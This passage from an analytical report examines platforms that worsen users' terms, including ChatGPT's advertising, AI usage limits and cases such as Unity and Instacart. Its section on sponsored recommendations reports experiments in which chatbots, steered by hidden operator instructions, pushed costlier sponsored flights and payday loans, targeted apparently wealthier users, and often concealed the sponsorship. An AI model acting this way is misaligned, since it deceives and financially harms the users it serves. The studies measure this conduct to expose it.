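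The FTC gave notice of its appeal on 20 January 2026 (Bloomberg Law, *US FTC to Appeal Court Ruling on Meta Win in Monopoly Case*, 2026). It argues that the trial court should have asked whether Meta had a monopoly when the FTC sued, not at the time of the trial (Koenig, *FTC Tells DC Circ. That Meta Monopoly Judge Botched Timing*, 2026). Twenty-eight states and the District of Columbia back the *Brief for Texas et al. as Amici Curiae in Support of Appellant*. The appeals court had not scheduled a hearing by 27 August, when the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) filed a brief supporting Meta. The FTC was still pressing its case in October (MediaPost, *FTC Presses To Revive Antitrust Case Against Meta*, 2026). A group of users is also appealing in a separate lawsuit, which alleges that Facebook's monopoly let it take their personal data without paying for it (MediaPost, *Meta Users Press Appeals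 Court To Reinstate Monopoly Claims*, 2026).

### Privacy is the best-documented reversal

The privacy case comes closest to passing the four-part test. Facebook's denials and its later announcement have known dates, code on other websites carried out the change automatically, and the stock listing and the decline of rivals both came before the change, though it is uncertain which mattered more. Facebook was already collecting some of the data while it was reassuring users, so their earlier terms were never quite as good as they seemed.

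The evidence on paid reach is weaker. Businesses lost unpaid reach while Facebook was selling them paid reach, but the feed was also getting more crowded, and the claim that Facebook planned the shift rests largely on critics' accounts. Feed quality has been measured best, but there is the least agreement about what the measurements mean. Users now see fewer posts from friends and more ads and videos from strangers, but in Meta's experiments they spent more time on the apps when shown the videos, and barely more when the ads were removed.

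## AI assistants: cheap access, advertising and usage limits

OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot built on a language model, for free in November 2022. By October 2026 more than 1.2 billion people were using it each week, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. ChatGPT carried no ads for its first three years. Since February 2026 OpenAI has shown ads to people on its cheapest plans, while promising that the ads won't influence ChatGPT's answers.

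### Access below cost

More than 90 percent of ChatGPT's users don't pay for a subscription, according to The State of Brand, a marketing publication. Answering their questions takes expensive computing, so free users cost more to serve the more they use the product. OpenAI has sometimes given away its paid plans too. In November 2025, it began offering people in India a free year of Go, its cheapest subscription.

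*ChatGPT Shows Ads* puts OpenAI's 2025 revenue at $20 billion and its computing costs at more than $9 billion. The $20 billion is the yearly rate OpenAI had reached by the end of 2025, so it earned less than that over the year. It also had staff and other costs. Microsoft, which owned around 30 percent of OpenAI, reported that its share of OpenAI's losses cut its own net income by $3.1 billion between July and September 2025. OpenAI therefore probably lost about $10 billion in those three months, though some of that may have been accounting charges.

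In January 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company was losing money even on its $200-a-month plan because people used it more than expected. Like Uber's early passengers, these subscribers were paying less than the service cost to provide, so their terms were likely to get worse even if OpenAI never gained any power over them.

### Ads arrive in ChatGPT

In 2024 Altman called ads "a last resort", according to The State of Brand. By June 2025 he had softened, saying on OpenAI's podcast that he wasn't totally against ads, but that changing answers in favour of whoever paid more would destroy users' trust.

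Competition then delayed the ads. On 2 December 2025, with Google's Gemini gaining on ChatGPT, Altman declared a "code red" that put all the company's resources into improving the chatbot and postponed advertising, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI finally pulls trigger on ChatGPT ads after monthslong delay*. The code red moved engineers away from a revenue target, as one would expect of a company whose users can easily leave, whereas Google's code yellow of 2019 had moved engineers towards one. But OpenAI announced its advertising plans soon after, on 16 January.

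ChatGPT began showing ads on 9 February. OpenAI said in *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) that it would label the ads and keep them visually separate from answers, and that advertisers would never see people's conversations. It listed "independent and unbiased" answers among the things that "will always remain true". Google's founders had made a similar promise about their unpaid results.

That promise hasn't changed, but much else has. The table compares the launch post with OpenAI's help page *Ads in ChatGPT* and later announcements. Digiday's *‘Expand thoughtfully’* is the source for the extension of ads to logged-out Americans, and another Digiday report is the source for the product carousels.

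| | February 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Countries | United States | 89 |
| Who may see ads | Logged-in adults on the Free and Go plans | Some logged-out people as well |
| Which ad comes first | The one most relevant to the chat | Depends on relevance and advertisers' bids, among other things |
| Format | One product, below an answer | Also carousels of products, and several images while ChatGPT makes a picture |
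| Effect on answers, according to OpenAI | None | None |

The country count comes from OpenAI; The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* gives 83. Schwartz (2026) reported in *OpenAI's ChatGPT Gets Wider Ads, Multi-Image Ads Expands, Expansion & More* that OpenAI also introduced a wider standard ad and opened its multi-image ads to all advertisers at the end of October.

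OpenAI now sells ads much as Google does. OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT: The Basics*, a guide for advertisers, describes a second-price auction weighted by relevance and suggests starting with a maximum bid of $3 to $5 a click. OpenAI could therefore raise prices through settings that advertisers can't see, as Google and Amazon can, though there is no evidence that it has.

A change in how OpenAI charges advertisers has also changed its incentives. At first, advertisers paid $60 for every thousand times an ad appeared and had to commit at least $200,000, according to PPC Land's *ChatGPT ads finally leave the US*. OpenAI earned the $60 whether or not anybody clicked. By late August, in most campaigns, advertisers bid for clicks or for results such as sales. At $4 a click, showing an ad a thousand times earns OpenAI $40 if 1 percent of viewers click and $80 if 2 percent do. OpenAI can increase clicks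 by making ads more relevant, which helps users, or by making them more prominent, which may not.

ChatGPT's advertising revenue reached a rate of $100 million a year within six weeks, according to PPC Land, and $1 billion by 31 August, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). That is still less than $1 a year for each of ChatGPT's billion weekly users, many of whom see no ads. Ads would have to earn nine times as much to cover even the computing costs of 2025, so OpenAI has a strong reason to show more of them or charge more for each.

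OpenAI is already trying new kinds of advertising. In September it began testing Sponsored Agents, chatbots that a business pays for and that people can talk to after clicking an ad, according to OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI*. This keeps the promise about ChatGPT's own answers, but a person who has just gotten advice from ChatGPT may give the business's chatbot some of the same trust.

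Free ChatGPT users can turn off ads at no charge, an option Google's and Facebook's users mostly lacked, but they then get fewer messages and lose tools such as image generation. When they reach the lower message limit, ChatGPT may offer them the choice of upgrading to a paid plan or turning ads back on. Go subscribers pay but still see ads and can't turn them off. The Plus, Pro and business plans have no ads. According to *ChatGPT Shows Ads*, OpenAI says it will always offer some way to avoid ads, but it did not rule out putting them on other paid plans.

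The ads meet part of the four-part test. Free users had a service without ads until a known date, many now see ads or accept lower limits, and an automated auction chooses which ads they see. Their overall terms may not be worse, though, if the ads pay for better models or more messages than OpenAI would otherwise have offered. No dated change made OpenAI less dependent on free users' goodwill, either. It needed money both before and after February 2026, and it had just postponed the ads because a rival was catching up. So far the ads look more like a way to fund a subsidised service than a way to exploit captive users.

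### What other companies promise

Five days before ChatGPT showed its first ads, Anthropic promised to keep its assistant, Claude, ad-free. In *Claude is a space to think*, the company said it wanted Claude to act "unambiguously in our users' interests" and that ads in conversations would undermine this. It added that it would explain its reasons if it ever had to revisit the decision.

The promise costs Anthropic less than it would cost OpenAI, because Anthropic earns most of its money from businesses and subscribers and has far fewer free users to pay for. It was also good marketing, and that month Anthropic ran Super Bowl commercials mocking ads in chatbots. But because the promise was so public, breaking it would be more embarrassing, which gives Anthropic a selfish reason to keep it. The promise doesn't remove every conflict of interest, because a company that sells subscriptions can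 still gain by setting limits that push people towards a more expensive plan.

Unlike OpenAI, the AI search company Perplexity was phasing out ads by February 2026 after trying them, citing users' trust, according to *The Era of Ad-Supported AI* (2026).

Google treats its two main AI products differently. *Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) notes that Google put ads in its AI Overviews on desktop computers in May 2025 and had extended them to eleven more countries by December. In January 2026 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said there were no plans for ads in the Gemini app. That is weaker than a promise, since a company with no plans now can make them later. Google can afford to wait because its search ads bring in so much money.

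Since December 2025, Meta has used people's conversations with its assistant in many countries to choose the ads they see on Facebook and Instagram. A chatbot can serve advertisers this way without showing ads itself, which makes the practice less visible.

### Limits on heavy use

Flat subscriptions work only if light users pay for heavy ones. Suppose ten people each pay $20 a month. Nine of them use $5 of computing and one uses $100, so the company spends $145 and has $55 left. If two of the light users then start running AI agents all day and use $100 each, the company spends $335 and loses $135, even though its prices and the unit cost of computing haven't changed.

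Usage limits also changed for AI coding tools, which can work for hours without supervision. In June 2025 Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, changed what its $20 plan included. Instead of 500 fast requests a month, customers got $20 worth of AI model use at the model makers' prices. Some used this up quickly and received bills they hadn't expected. In July Cursor apologised for explaining the change badly and offered refunds.

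That August, Anthropic added weekly limits to its subscriptions. It said the limits would affect fewer than 5 percent of subscribers. It also said some people had been running its coding tool, Claude Code, around the clock, sharing accounts or reselling access. One customer on a $200 plan had used tens of thousands of dollars' worth of computing.

These documented changes gave some subscribers less for the same money. They aren't evidence of extraction, because the customers who lost the most had cost the companies far more than they paid. A stronger case would need evidence that a company tightened its limits after the cost of serving customers fell, or after customers could no longer leave. Customers usually can't check this because companies seldom publish what a typical subscriber costs to serve.

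Even published limits are easy to overlook. The programmer Simon Willison was surprised to find that ChatGPT's models could process much less text at once on cheap plans than he had assumed. The limits were 16,000 tokens (short pieces of text) on the free plan, 32,000 on Go and Plus and 128,000 on Pro, while the model could handle 400,000. An archived page he found showed the same differences in September 2025, so they had been in place for months and were not a recent cut.

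### Has the model got worse?

People often complain that a chatbot has become lazier or less intelligent. The company may have switched to a cheaper model or introduced a bug. Users may also have started giving it harder tasks or stopped being impressed by what it does well.

A well-known study shows how hard it is to measure such changes. In 2023 Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou, of Stanford and Berkeley, gave the March and June versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 the same questions. In their first results, the share of prime numbers it correctly identified had fallen from 98 percent to 2 percent. But every number in that test was prime. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor showed that the March version called almost every number prime, whereas the June version called almost every number composite. This switch from one bad guess to another mattered to people whose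 software relied on the model, but the test didn't show that the model had lost an ability.

Users who complain that an AI assistant has gotten worse are sometimes right. In September 2025, after many users had complained about Claude's answers, Anthropic confirmed that three bugs had made them worse over the previous weeks. At its worst, one bug affected 16 percent of requests to one model. Anthropic said it never lowers quality because of demand or server load. Users couldn't tell from their own experience whether a mistake or cost-cutting had caused the decline.

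No one has shown through measurement that an AI assistant's maker deliberately made its model worse once users depended on it. Showing this would require repeated tests of the product people use, with the same questions each time and enough of them to rule out chance. Tests of the versions sold to software developers aren't enough, because a company can change the instructions, limits or choice of model in its own app.

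### Models told to favour a sponsor

Experiments can show what assistants would do if their operators asked them to favour a sponsor. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested 23 models as flight-booking assistants. The operator's instructions, which users don't see, encouraged each model to favour certain airlines but didn't require it to. The model then had to recommend either a cheap flight or a sponsored one that cost about twice as much.

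Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the expensive flight more than half the time. The rates varied widely among the leading companies' models:

| Model | Recommended the sponsored flight |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast (xAI) | 83% |
| GPT-5.1 (OpenAI) | 50% |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 37% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus (Anthropic) | 28% |

Such advice can cost users much more than the company gains. If it leads a customer to buy a $1,300 sponsored flight instead of a $600 one, a company earning a 10 percent commission makes $130, while the customer spends an extra $700.

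On average, models recommended the expensive flight 64 percent of the time to people who seemed well off and 49 percent of the time to people who seemed poor. They inferred wealth from details in the request, such as the person's job. This resembles dynamic pricing, except that nobody programmed a rule to charge richer people more.

In another test, the user had already chosen an airline that wasn't a sponsor, but the models often brought up the sponsored flight anyway. Wu and colleagues found no false statements about either flight, but when models mentioned the sponsored one, they failed to disclose the sponsorship 65 percent of the time on average. Claude 4.5 Opus was among the least likely to recommend the expensive flight, but it failed to disclose the sponsorship 98 percent of the time.

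When the operator instructed the models to act only in the customer's interest, many recommended the sponsored flight less often, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini mostly recommended it more often, in many cases over 90 percent of the time.

Asking the assistant for a neutral table comparing the flights worked much better. Maier and colleagues repeated the experiment with ten open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and two older OpenAI models. When the user asked for the table first, the rate of sponsored recommendations fell from 46.9 percent to 1.0 percent for the open models and from 53 percent to zero for OpenAI's. The table probably helps because it puts the two prices side by side. It would help less if the assistant chose which flights to list and left out the cheapest. Users also have to suspect a problem before they think of asking for a table.

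Both studies also tested a harmful product by having the models promote payday lenders, which make short-term loans at very high interest, to people in financial trouble. Wu and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 recommended such loans 71 percent of the time. Maier and colleagues counted promotions in 958 of 1,000 replies from the open models and in all 200 from OpenAI's. Their count is uncertain because it includes any reply that contained a phrase such as "payday loan", even in a warning. They checked 30 replies and put the error rate below 2 percent, but even if those 30 contained no errors, the true rate could be as high as 10 percent.

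Maier and colleagues also found that small technical choices could greatly change the results. In one early version, they let the model that graded the replies see the tested model's private reasoning. That reasoning mentioned sponsors, so the grader concluded that the user had been told about them. The measured rate of hidden sponsorship was 3 percent, compared with roughly 96 percent in the original study. The exact percentages deserve less trust than the general finding, which held up in both studies.

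The operator's instructions strongly affect how a chatbot presents sponsored products. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), chatbots recommended books, some of them sponsored. Without an instruction to persuade, the models described sponsored and other books in almost the same way. When told to persuade, they used superlatives and emotional language for sponsored books far more often, a difference of 96 percentage points in one version of the test. They also added caveats to the other books. They rarely made outright false claims.

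None of this shows that ChatGPT favours its advertisers. OpenAI says its ads run on systems separate from the model that writes the answers, and that ChatGPT doesn't see the ads by default. The experiments show why that separation matters, because a few sentences of hidden instructions would be enough to end it. They are also directly relevant to Sponsored Agents, which a business pays for to win customers.

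### Why a slanted answer is hard to see

When an ad is labelled, people can see that somebody paid for it and can ignore it or trust it less. Researchers can also count labelled ads, as they did for Google's hotel searches. A sponsored recommendation inside a chatbot's answer may look exactly like honest advice. A search page also shows competing results further down, while a chatbot may give only one suggestion and a convincing reason for it.

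*Ads that Talk Back* (2024) describes an experiment in which 179 people used a chatbot with no ads, labelled ads or hidden ads. Participants struggled to spot the hidden ads and rated those answers higher than answers with labelled ads, so a company that watched only its users' ratings could conclude that hidden ads were harmless. Once participants learned about the ads, they found them manipulative. The ads reduced the model's scores on some standard tests by only about 2 percent, so ordinary measures of quality might not reveal them.

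One person would find it almost impossible to detect a small slant in an assistant's answers. Suppose an assistant recommends a certain hotel chain in 20 percent of its answers about travel when the chain doesn't pay, and in 26 percent when it does. Someone who asks ten travel questions a year would expect two or three recommendations either way. A researcher who asked 1,000 questions without payment and 1,000 with it would expect 200 and 260 recommendations, a difference too large to attribute to chance.

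Researchers could test OpenAI's promise by asking the same questions from accounts with and without ads. But this would reveal a slant only if it was confined to accounts with ads. If the slant came from the model's training, it would appear in the answers to both kinds of account, and researchers would need an older or independent model for comparison.

*Advertising in AI systems* (2025) raises the related problem of removing a model's bias towards advertisers. Companies train their models on people's reactions to answers. If some of those answers contain sponsored text, the model may learn to favour the sponsor, and developers lack practical ways to remove only that influence. The model might therefore go on recommending a product after the advertiser stops paying.

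### How easily users can leave

Assistants lack the network effect that kept people on Facebook. A person can move to another chatbot without persuading her friends to join her, and she can use several at once. Many coding tools also let customers switch between models from different companies.

Competitors can also match an older model cheaply. The research group Epoch AI estimated in March 2025 that the price of reaching a given test score was falling by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the test. If a company makes its assistant much worse, a rival may soon be able to offer the old quality at a very low price. This protects people who need the best model less than those satisfied with last year's abilities, because the best model may have few substitutes.

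Open-weight models also limit exploitation, because their makers can't add ads to copies people already have or charge more for them. But they don't protect users from sponsorship when another company runs them. The ten open models that Maier and colleagues tested recommended the expensive flight almost half the time. Users are safer running a model themselves, since they then write its instructions, but most people don't have the equipment or the patience.

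Switching assistants is also becoming harder in some ways. An assistant with a record of a user's work, health and family can give better advice than one without it. Users who switch also have to spend time reconnecting their email, calendars and company files. Habit may matter more than either, since many people in the search experiment kept Bing as their default after researchers switched them to it.

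Companies can make it easier to switch assistants if they choose to. ChatGPT lets users download their past conversations, and Anthropic lets users import memories from other assistants into Claude. Facebook offered a similar tool for people coming from MySpace when it was the challenger, then opposed such tools once it was dominant. Anthropic's import tool is therefore weak evidence of how it would behave as the market leader. Anthropic risks more by making it just as easy to take memories out of Claude, because that helps its own customers leave.

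Advertising gives OpenAI another reason to keep memories about its users. If people leave the personalisation settings on, OpenAI can use their past chats and memories to choose ads, although it isn't doing this at first in the European Economic Area or Switzerland. The longer someone uses ChatGPT, the more they would lose by leaving and the more precisely advertisers can reach them.

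## Cases where the reversal was withdrawn or did not come

Before 2015 Google halved the number of ads on its mobile search pages. The software company Unity cancelled a fee it had announced, and Wikipedia has never carried ads. The five reversals alone aren't enough to determine which circumstances mattered, because companies that kept their terms may also have had locked-in users and impatient investors. The cases in this section allow a comparison, but they are few and not a random sample.

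### How Google measured ad blindness

When a company shows people more ads, they usually click on more of them at first. Over the following months they may also learn to ignore ads, but the extra clicks hide this. *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) describes how Google separated the two effects. Google showed one group of users a changed set of ads, usually for about three months, and then went back to treating that group and a control group identically. Any remaining difference in clicking had to come from what the first group had learned.

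Suppose both groups normally click on 10 ads per 100 searches. With more ads on the page, the first group clicks on 11.5, a gain of 15 percent. When its pages return to normal, it clicks on only 8, which means it has learned to ignore a fifth of the ads it would once have clicked. If Google had kept the extra ads, clicks would have settled at about 9.2, or 8 percent below the original level.

To track the learning as it happened, Google also showed the changed ads to a second group of users, picked anew each day. On any given day both groups saw the same ads, but only the first had been seeing them for weeks.

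*Focus on the Long-Term* (2015) found that people's willingness to click on ads changed because of the quality of the ads they had already seen. Irrelevant ads and poor landing pages led people to ignore ads, and good ones made them more willing to click. Google used such studies when it added the ad-blindness penalty to its auction score in 2011. It later cut the ad load on its mobile search pages by about 50 percent over two years, which Hohnhold and colleagues said was good for both users and the business.

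Ad blindness lets users punish Google without leaving it, so it can restrain even a company with no serious rival. But the strength of that restraint depends on how many clicks Google loses, and in this case it doesn't seem to have lasted. By 2019 Nick Fox was complaining inside Google about two and a half screens of ads on mobile searches. Better ads may have let Google show more of them without making people ignore them, or the pressure for revenue may have outweighed the earlier findings, but the 2015 study can't show which.

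### Pandora's 21-month experiment

Pandora, an American internet radio service, interrupts its free music with audio ads. From June 2014 to April 2016, it divided listeners into groups that heard different numbers of ads and kept each listener in the same group throughout. *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising* (Goli, Huang and colleagues, 2024) reports the results for almost 35 million listeners.

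Nine groups had three, four or six ad breaks an hour, with an average of one, one and a half or two ads in each break. Pandora couldn't sell every slot and changed the ads only in its phone apps, so the groups actually heard between 2.7 and 5.0 ads an hour on average.

Each extra ad per hour on Pandora reduced listening in the final month of the experiment by 2.1 percent. Most of the loss came from people who listened on fewer days or stopped using Pandora. The effect took 12 to 15 months to level off, so an experiment of a month or two would have measured only about a third of it.

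This supports the idea that short tests understate how much a platform loses by exploiting its users. But even the full effect was small. The control group heard about 3.6 ads an hour, so one more ad an hour was an increase of 28 percent. If listening falls by 2.1 percent, Pandora still plays about 25 percent more ads in total. A manager who trusted the short test would have expected about 27 percent. Unless the extra ads sold for much less, knowing the long-run effect on listening would hardly have changed the decision.

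The extra ad also led about 1.4 more listeners in every thousand to buy the ad-free version and 3.4 more to stop listening. Goli and colleagues couldn't say whether more ads would be profitable overall, because their agreement with Pandora barred them from discussing company policy. The experiment shows that Pandora measured its long-run losses, but not that those losses led it to limit ads.

Pandora then ran another experiment on more than seven million users for 18 months. *Personalizing Ad Load to Optimize Subscription and Ad Revenues* used the results to work out how each listener would respond to more ads. According to Goli and colleagues, moving ads from some listeners to others could raise subscription profits without reducing advertising profits, though perhaps at listeners' expense. The same kind of measurement that led Google to show fewer ads can also help a company decide which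 users to show more ads.

Other experiments suggest that the losses from ads are often small:

- Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2026) had 1,810 Facebook users install a browser extension. Hiding 82 percent of their ads raised the time they spent on Facebook by only 6 percent.
- A search engine showed half of its users fewer prominent ads for two months in 2017, in an experiment on nearly 3 million people that the Stanford Graduate School of Business describes. People who saw more ads used the search engine more, perhaps because some of the ads were useful.

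### Unity's fee for each installation

Unity makes a game engine, the software that developers use to build games and that the finished games need to run. Larger developers paid a subscription, and small ones used it free. On 12 September 2023 Unity announced that from January it would charge a fee each time someone installed a game made with its engine, once the game passed certain thresholds. The fee would also apply to games already on sale. GamesIndustry.biz's *Developers switch off Unity ads in Runtime Fee protest* gives Unity's own example, in which a studio with 300,000 installations in a month would owe $23,500.

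Developers knew about the fee before they owed anything, because Unity had to tell them. Few could move a half-finished game to another engine, and changing engines for the next game wouldn't cancel the fee on old ones. But many mobile studios also earned money from ads supplied by Unity, which kept part of the proceeds, and they could switch those ads off immediately. Sixteen studios did so within days, and more than 500 companies and developers soon joined the protest, according to TechRadar's *Unity's Runtime Fee policy forces studios to push back*.

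Unity apologised ten days after announcing the fee. *An open letter to our community* (Whitten, 2023) exempted any game that earned less than $1 million a year, and existing games unless their makers moved them to a new version of the engine. Developers who still owed the fee could pay 2.5 percent of revenue instead if that was less, and would report the figures themselves.

A year later, Unity's new chief executive, Bromberg, cancelled the fee for games entirely. In *A message to our community*, Bromberg (2024) wrote that price increases "needn't come in a novel and controversial new form". He raised the price of the Pro subscription by 8 percent and of Enterprise, the plan for the largest studios, by 25 percent. He also doubled the revenue limit for the free plan to $200,000. Unity (2025) announced a further 5 percent increase to both paid plans from January 2026, so Pro cost about 13 percent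 more than two years before.

Some of Unity's largest customers now face a charge similar to the one they defeated. Developers told Mobilegamer.biz, for its report *Unity risks fresh backlash with new fee demands*, that Unity was asking Enterprise customers to commit to spending between $250,000 and $2 million a year, depending on their revenue. The money counts towards subscriptions and support, but a studio that needs only $100,000 of these would have to pay at least $150,000 more than it wanted to. The developers said Unity had threatened to revoke the licences of those who refused. Unity (2026) confirms in its June terms that Enterprise customers may face minimum spending commitments.

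The same terms rule out a per-installation fee or a revenue share for games made with Unity 6 or earlier. That promise doesn't cover Unity 7, which is due in early 2027 according to Indie Tooling's *What ships in Unity 6.7 LTS, and what waits for Unity 7* (2026).

It is uncertain how much the threat of losing customers mattered. GamesRadar+ had interviewed ten developers about the original fee, and many were looking for another engine. Yet Unity reported that its subscription revenue grew by 15 percent in the last quarter of 2024. That figure excludes developers who left the free plan, and some of the growth may have come from higher bills. The ad boycott threatened Unity's income sooner than a slow move to other engines would have. PocketGamer.biz's *Unity charts a new path forward without the "catastrophic" Runtime Fee* lists the loss of the previous chief executive's job among the consequences.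 Unity still lost $664 million in 2024, so the need for money that led to the fee remained after the protest.

### Instacart's price tests

Instacart is an American app for ordering groceries from local shops. In 2022 it bought Eversight, whose software helps retailers test prices. In 2023 Instacart began offering price tests on individual items to ten retail partners, according to Quartz. Two people ordering the same item from the same shop at the same moment could then see different prices.

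A shopper sees only one price, so she cannot notice such a test by herself. Consumer Reports and two campaign groups had 437 volunteers in four cities fill their online baskets at the same time. Some prices differed by as much as 23 percent between customers, according to Customer Experience Dive. The groups published their findings on 9 December 2025, more than two years after Instacart began offering the tests.

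Instacart ended its pricing tests on 22 December, saying they had left some people "questioning the prices they see". Shoppers could easily go to the shop themselves or try another delivery app, but Instacart also faced pressure from politicians and regulators. Consumer Reports' *Instacart Stops Pricing Tests on Its Platform Amid Outrage From Customers* lists letters from at least 12 members of Congress, a Senate bill against individual pricing and a reported FTC investigation, all in the two weeks before the tests ended. On 18 December, the company also agreed to refund $60 million in an unrelated FTC case about misleading subscriptions and delivery fees. Nobody has published figures on how many customers left, so the evidence doesn't show how much of the decision was due to customers' anger and how much to fear of regulators.

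Retailers and food brands may still use Instacart to test promotions and discounts on different customers, so they keep much of their ability to charge people different prices. If two people see cereal at $5 and one gets a $1 coupon, they pay different prices, as they would have in a price test. Shoppers still can't tell what other people were offered, though they may find a coupon fairer.

The harm to shoppers is also uncertain. Groundwork Collaborative's *Facing Backlash and FTC Probe, Instacart Ends Pricing Experiments* (2025), a statement from one of the campaign groups, says the practice could cost a family as much as $1,200 a year. A family would lose that much only if it kept getting the high prices. If the tests assigned prices at random, it would pay more for some items and less for others. The greater danger was probably that a retailer could learn from a test that few people refused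 the higher price, and then charge it to everybody.

### Wikipedia and India's payment network

Wikipedia began in 2001 and has belonged since 2003 to the Wikimedia Foundation, an American non-profit that depends mainly on donations and has no shareholders who could receive profits from ads.

Wikipedia's contributors could leave easily because its licence lets anyone copy the articles. In February 2002, after the co-founder Larry Sanger mentioned that the site might carry ads, a group of Spanish-speaking contributors moved their work to a new encyclopedia at the University of Seville. Jimmy Wales, the other founder, ruled out ads, and later that year Wikipedia moved from a .com address to a .org one.

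Wikipedia is still free and has no commercial ads, but its appeals for donations have caused friction. In 2022 volunteers on the English-language site objected to banners that they thought made Wikipedia sound short of money, and the Wikimedia Foundation rewrote them. The foundation spent about $169 million in the year to June 2023, only about $3 million of it on web hosting. Managers of a non-profit can still want a bigger budget, even though they can't pay the surplus to owners.

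India's Unified Payments Interface, or UPI, limits how much a successful company can gain from locking in its users. The National Payments Corporation of India, a non-profit company owned mainly by banks, launched the network in 2016. People use it through competing apps such as PhonePe and Google Pay. A customer with one app can pay a shopkeeper who uses another, so the network effect applies to UPI as a whole. If PhonePe treated a customer badly, she could link the same bank account to Google Pay and still pay everyone she had paid before.

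Ordinary UPI payments from a bank account were still free for both customers and shops at the end of 2025. The government has banned merchant fees on these payments since January 2020, so competition alone doesn't explain why they are free. The government also pays banks and apps to handle small purchases, and set aside 15 billion rupees for this in the 2024–25 financial year. Banks and payment companies have asked for a fee on large merchants, so a policy change could end these terms.

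PhonePe and Google Pay have introduced charges where the rules allow them. Both added small fees for topping up mobile phones, and Google Pay began charging for some bills paid by card. Together they handle more than 80 percent of UPI payments. In 2020 the payments corporation announced a 30 percent limit on any app's share, but it later postponed enforcement to the end of 2026. The two companies dominate the network even though it is shared, but sharing it has made it harder for them to use that dominance to raise the price of an ordinary payment.

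### What separates these cases from the reversals

The table compares the two withdrawn changes with two that lasted.

| Change | How visible it was | What those affected could do | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unity's installation fee | Unity announced it in advance | Switch off Unity's ads at once; use another engine next time | Unity cancelled it but raised subscription prices |
| Instacart's price tests | Hidden for over two years | Shop elsewhere, once they knew | Instacart ended them but still allows discount tests |
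| Google's auction changes | Hidden among ordinary price movements | Buy fewer clicks | Google kept raising prices |
| Facebook's use of browsing data for ads | Facebook announced it | Leave, and lose touch with friends there | Facebook kept it |

Instacart provides the strongest evidence that public exposure can make a company back down. Between November and December 2025, its owners stayed the same, its rivals were much the same, and its customers could leave just as easily. But the public found out about its price tests, and Instacart ended them within two weeks. Amazon allegedly paused its Nessie pricing algorithm when the press was watching, which also suggests that exposure matters. Facebook, however, announced its tracking change openly and went ahead, which shows that exposure isn't enough unless the company also fears how people will respond.

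That fear needn't depend on users leaving for good. Developers were locked in to Unity's engine for their existing games, but they could cut off the company's advertising income from those games. They could therefore make the loss in the repeated-game condition large and immediate, even though switching engines was slow. This plausibly hastened Unity's retreat, but no one has shown how much of the retreat it explains. At Instacart, regulators may have mattered more than customers.

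Companies in both groups measured long-run losses. Google measured ad blindness and cut its mobile ads, but it also tested how far it could raise advertisers' prices. Meta and Amazon measured how users responded to ads and showed more of them. Measuring the loss protects users if the loss is larger than the gain, and Pandora's figures suggest that it often isn't. Managers must also be willing to wait for the loss to appear. That took more than a year at Pandora, whereas Dischler was trying to meet a target for the current quarter.

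The idea that non-profit ownership keeps a platform from turning extractive is mostly a guess. Wikipedia's non-profit status removes the simplest motive for adding ads, but its free licence would also let contributors leave with its content if it added them. One example is not enough to tell which matters more. UPI doesn't isolate the effect of ownership either, because it combines a non-profit operator with a shared network, a legal ban on fees and a public subsidy. Non-profit status is also not always a lasting barrier. OpenAI began as a non-profit in 2015 and now sells ads through a for-profit company.

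## Which early signs predicted the reversals

An early sign helps predict reversals only if it is more common among platforms that later reverse than among those that don't. Much of what the five companies did early on looks like a warning in hindsight. Uber sold rides below cost, Google and Facebook earned their money from advertisers, and Amazon tested how other shops reacted to its prices. But Meituan also sold meals below cost, Pandora also earned money from advertisers, and Google's tests once led it to show fewer ads.

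### What a sign is worth

Suppose 200 platforms treat their users well today, and 100 of them will later reverse. A common sign appears in 90 of the 100 that will reverse and in 60 of the 100 that won't. Of the 150 platforms with this sign, 90 reverse, so seeing it raises the probability of a reversal only from 50 to 60 percent. A rare sign appears in 50 of those that will reverse and in 5 of the others. Of the 55 platforms with this sign, 50 reverse, so seeing it raises the probability to 91 percent. The rare sign is therefore a much better warning, even though the common one would appear in almost every history of a reversal.

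Lacking the common sign is stronger evidence against a reversal than lacking the rare one. Only 10 of the platforms that will reverse lack the common sign, compared with 40 of the others, so its absence lowers the probability of reversal to 20 percent. The absence of the rare sign lowers it only to about 34 percent.

These results also depend on how common reversals are, which nobody knows. If only 40 of the 200 platforms reverse, the common sign raises the probability of reversal from 20 to 27 percent, and the rare one to 71 percent.

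Several weak signs can add up to a strong one, but only if they are independent. Three independent signs, each as common as the one above, would raise a 50 percent chance of a reversal to 77 percent. But slowing growth may itself lead a company to change its targets and start testing higher prices, in which case the three signs together are little better evidence than one.

### Eight signs compared

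The table gives one dated example of each sign. The last column lists cases where the same sign appeared but no lasting reversal followed, or none has so far.

| Sign | Example | Date of sign | Date of reversal | Could outsiders see it then? | Same sign, no lasting reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prices below cost | Uber | By 2015 | 2023, for British drivers | Yes | Chinese food delivery; ChatGPT so far |
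| Revenue from someone other than the user | Google Search | 2000 | By 2016 | Yes | Pandora |
| Growing lock-in or exclusive contracts | Facebook | 2008 to 2014 | 2014 | Mostly | Unity; India's payment apps |
| Less information for checking terms | Uber | After February 2023 | February 2023 | Yes, drivers could | None found |
| Removal of an opt-out | Google's ad auction | 2014 | 2017 | Yes, advertisers could | None found |
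| Tests of what people tolerate | Amazon's Nessie | Early 2010s | 2014 or 2015 | No | Pandora; Google's mobile ads |
| Slowing growth | Google's ad auction | By 2018 | 2017 and 2019 | Partly | Not known |
| New target or leadership | Facebook's stock listing | May 2012 | June 2014 | Yes | Unity |

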